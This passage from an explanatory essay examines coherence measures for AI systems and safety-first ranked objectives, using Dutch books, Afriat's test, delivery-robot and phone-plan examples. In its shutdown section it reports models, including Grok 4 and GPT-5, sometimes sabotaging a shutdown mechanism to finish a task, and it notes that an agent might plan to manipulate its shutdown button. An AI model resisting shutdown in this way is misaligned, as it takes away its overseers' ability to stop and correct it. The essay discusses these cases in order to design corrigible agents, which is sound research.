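If some objective fits all the answers, the penalty is zero. A zero penalty also means that some objective fits, except that the penalty for ordinary purchases can be zero despite a contradiction if another basket would have cost exactly as much as the one the model bought. Drawing the prices at random makes such ties practically impossible. For probabilities, the objective is a single probability distribution. In one especially incoherent set of answers from Andrews and Sarkar's study, the model gave 40% to a small fall in the share price, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either. The first two add up to 78.33%, so a bettor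 can buy those two claims, sell the third, and gain 3.34 cents on three $1 bets, or about 1.11 cents per dollar. Raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third by about 1.11 percentage points each is also the smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction. The guaranteed profit per dollar always equals the smallest adjustment of this kind, so if the profit is zero, the answers already fit some probability distribution.

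For purchases, the objective is a utility function. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread. When an apple costs $1 and a loaf $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When the prices are the other way round, it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function fits a set of purchases exactly when we can give each purchase t a utility uₜ and a positive value λₜ for an extra dollar, such that

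uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at prices t − amount spent on basket t)

for every pair of purchases. Here the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 both times. The first basket must therefore have a higher utility than the second, and the second a higher utility than the first, so no utilities fit. The contradiction disappears once we ignore any alternative that would have saved 20% or less, so the score is 0.8 and the penalty 0.2. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in a study by Chen and colleagues (2023), but the study used only two goods at a time, which gives a model few chances to contradict itself.

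Only the third penalty tests the independence condition, because the first two involve no choices between gambles. None of the three can make a model satisfy solvability, since no finite set of answers can refute that condition. A model with a penalty of zero might therefore still rank safety above everything else.

### Coherence without good judgement

Andrews holds that coherence is not enough, because a model's answers could be coherent and still fit a terrible objective. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody could construct a Dutch book against this forecaster, but anyone who followed the forecasts would lose money. Coherent preferences can be just as bad, and making a model with harmful aims more consistent might only make it pursue them more effectively. Andrews therefore wants developers to use the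 penalties alongside human feedback and tests of accuracy.

Training for coherence alone can go wrong. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an adversary that looked for profitable bets on claims and their negations. The available profit fell to about a hundredth of its original level, but in half the runs the models' answers became uninformative. For example, a model that gives 50% to every claim and 50% to its negation leaves this adversary no profitable bet. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed the problem without reducing accuracy. Contradictions also almost vanished in a larger model with 7 billion parameters, but it gave most of its answers with almost total confidence. Dragonevskiy regards part of its apparent coherence as confident degeneration.

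Andrews also notes that the penalties depend on the choice of conditions. Echenique and Saito's test penalizes an agent for preferring known to unknown probabilities, but a developer may want that caution. Other theories allow it, and economists have developed finite tests for some of them.

### Harms that no gain can outweigh

Some researchers want AI agents to violate solvability. In Shakerinava and colleagues' framework, an agent acting over many steps chooses the plan with the highest probability of avoiding a catastrophe. If plans tie, it chooses the one with the highest expected reward, given that it avoids a catastrophe.

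Suppose a delivery robot has a 10% chance of a catastrophe each time it crosses a dangerous junction. One route crosses one such junction and earns 2, and another crosses two and earns 10.

| Route | Probability of safety | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| One junction | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Two junctions | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |

The robot takes the first route. If both routes crossed one junction, their safety scores would tie, and the robot would take the route that earns 10.

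An ordinary reward system gives the robot a single number at each step. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that pairs of numbers work as well for planning, provided that preferences about the future don't depend on past events and that later rewards count for less. Under these conditions, a fixed rule gives the best action in each situation, wherever the robot starts, and the robot never needs to choose at random. They conclude that these properties don't depend on solvability.

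### Obeying a shutdown instruction

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply ranked objectives to AI agents that resist being turned off. They cite experiments in which several language models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They want an agent that shuts down when told to, doesn't otherwise try to cause its own shutdown, and remains useful.

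A simple design adds a bonus for obeying a shutdown command to the value of the agent's tasks. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task is worth up to 30. With three tasks left, the agent can gain at most 90 by blocking the shutdown, so it obeys. With four, it might gain 120, so it may block the shutdown. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks required. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but then plans worth ∞ + 5 and ∞ + 8 would be equal, and the agent couldn't choose sensibly between tasks. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank obedience first and the tasks second, which violates the Archimedean condition.

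The argument assumes that the total value of the tasks has no limit. If the developer capped that total at 90, a bonus of 100 would always outweigh it, and the agent could satisfy every condition of the theorem. Ranked objectives are therefore not the only solution. The model also takes the human's instruction as given. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that an agent planning ahead might accept a loss now so that it can manipulate the shutdown button later.

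### Letting people say they can't compare

Benavoli and colleagues also argue against completeness. In their model, an assistant tries to satisfy a person's preferences and can act, do nothing, or let the person decide. Suppose Nora is choosing between two phone plans. Plan A is cheaper, plan B protects her privacy better, and she has no settled view of how to weigh price against privacy. If she has to choose repeatedly, she may take A one day and B the next.

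An assistant could mistake Nora's reversals between plans A and B for errors. Suppose it is certain that A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 8, and it expects her to pick A 70% of the time. It then expects a value of 9.4 from asking her and 10 from choosing A itself, so it will never ask. If Nora can say that she can't compare the plans, the assistant no longer has to treat her reversals as mistakes.

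This is a good reason to let people report gaps in their preferences, but a weaker reason to give an assistant gaps of its own. Benavoli and colleagues' assistant does nothing when neither option is better by all of a person's standards, which could leave Nora with no phone. The example also depends on the assistant being certain what Nora values, since an unsure assistant might ask her anyway.

Benavoli and colleagues want the assistant to learn from a person's choices whether that person satisfies independence. If the person makes the Allais choices, the assistant would then make the same choices on her behalf, even if she might later regard one of them as a mistake.

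### When every action carries some risk

An agent with ranked objectives has the same problem as the doctor who put her patient's secret before everything else. Its lower objectives affect a choice only when the options carry exactly the same risk, which rarely happens. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that refuses to drive to fetch a coffee because driving might kill someone. In practice, an agent also has to estimate the risks, and two estimates will rarely be exactly equal, so estimation errors could determine its choices.

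Benavoli and colleagues think the shutdown instruction largely avoids this difficulty because it is clear what obeying means. It does avoid it if the top rank concerns only the agent's own obedience. If the top rank concerned the chance that every future shutdown succeeds, the problem would return, because almost anything the agent did could affect that chance slightly. The doctor who refused to sell a secret but accepted a small risk of theft relied on the same distinction.

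Another reply is to set a threshold below which risk doesn't matter. One version caps the total risk. Suppose the cap is 5%, a slow route is safe and worth 2, and a fast route has a 10% risk and an expected value of 10. The agent can't choose the fast route directly, but it can toss a coin to decide between the two. The coin toss has a 5% risk and an expected value of 6, so the agent ranks this mixture above both routes, which violates independence. If the coin selects the fast route, the agent has to take a 10% risk that it would have refused directly. Shakerinava and colleagues note that agents with such caps can violate both independence and continuity, whereas agents with ranked objectives violate only continuity.

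A threshold could instead apply to *differences* in risk. For example, an agent could treat two risks as equal if they differ by less than 10 in 100,000, and then choose the option with the higher value.

| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Value |
|---|---|---|
| X | None | 1 |
| Y | 6 in 100,000 | 2 |
| Z | 12 in 100,000 | 3 |

The agent prefers Y to X and Z to Y because the risks in each pair are close enough, but it prefers X to Z because their risks differ by 12 in 100,000. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent is open to a money pump. Comparing every option with the safest one available avoids the cycle, but then the agent chooses Z when only Y and Z are available, and switches to Y when X is added.

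The remaining option is to give the catastrophe a very large but finite penalty. If the catastrophe is as bad as losing 10 million ordinary tasks, the agent will accept a one-in-a-million risk of it to complete more than about 10 tasks. Such an agent satisfies all the theorem's conditions and can still drive to fetch a coffee. But it trades a risk of catastrophe for ordinary tasks, which advocates of ranked objectives wanted to prevent, and a developer who sets the penalty too low may not find out until the agent has accepted a risk it should have refused.

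### Other forms a capable mind could take

*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, an essay on an online forum, questions the view that any sufficiently intelligent agent will end up maximizing expected utility, whatever its developers want. It suggests that a mind may be able to develop in several stable ways, and that people and language models may come to resemble expected-utility maximizers partly because they take such maximizers as role models.

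Its main example is an economy, which can become better at producing what people want without satisfying independence. Suppose Ann wants a town to build a library and Bo wants a stadium. Ann has slightly more money, so the town builds the library. Now suppose there might be a flood, which Ann fears much more than Bo does. She spends most of her money on flood defences, so if the flood doesn't come, Bo can outbid her and the town builds the stadium. The possibility of a flood has changed what the town chooses when there is no flood.

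The essay calls this only a possible example, because it offers no theory of how an economy would protect itself against invaders or thieves. It also isn't clear that a single AI agent could be organized the same way. A reader replied that, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will affect it more than agents that also care about other things. The author answered that such agents might create others with different aims. For instance, a mind that wants to solve problems in one branch of mathematics might make researchers who enjoy mathematics in general, because supervising them constantly would take a lot of effort.

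### Whether the standard fits language models

The blog post *The Rationality of the Language Machines* questions whether mathematical rationality describes language models well. It argues that people mostly use them like consultants, in ordinary conversation, and that natural language "is not rational language" because its meanings are ambiguous and change over time. Andrews cites Tan and colleagues (2025) among those who dispute that theories of rational choice are a suitable foundation for the behaviour of language models.

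Ambiguity can explain some inconsistencies, such as different answers to a vague question about what someone would like. It can't easily explain why Gemini gave a 3% probability to at least 1,000 deaths and 10% to a death toll that reaches four figures, which is the same event. Blaming ambiguity also doesn't help a user who has to decide how much insurance to buy and gets a different probability each time the wording changes.

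Dragonevskiy better explains why such differences arise. Suppose half of a model's training texts come from people who assert a claim and half from people who deny it. Those who assert it write formally 70% of the time, and those who deny it write informally 70% of the time. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a 70% probability after a formal question and 30% after an informal one. A bettor could buy a bet on the claim for 30 cents, sell it for 70 cents and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

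The model's answers are correct as predictions of text, because style is evidence of what an author will write. But the style of a user's question isn't evidence of whether the claim is true, so a forecaster's answers shouldn't depend on it. Dragonevskiy proves that more data or a larger model won't remove the difference between the answers, because training to predict text never compares answers to the same question in two contexts. The proof doesn't cover the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which could reward a model for giving the same answer in both contexts.
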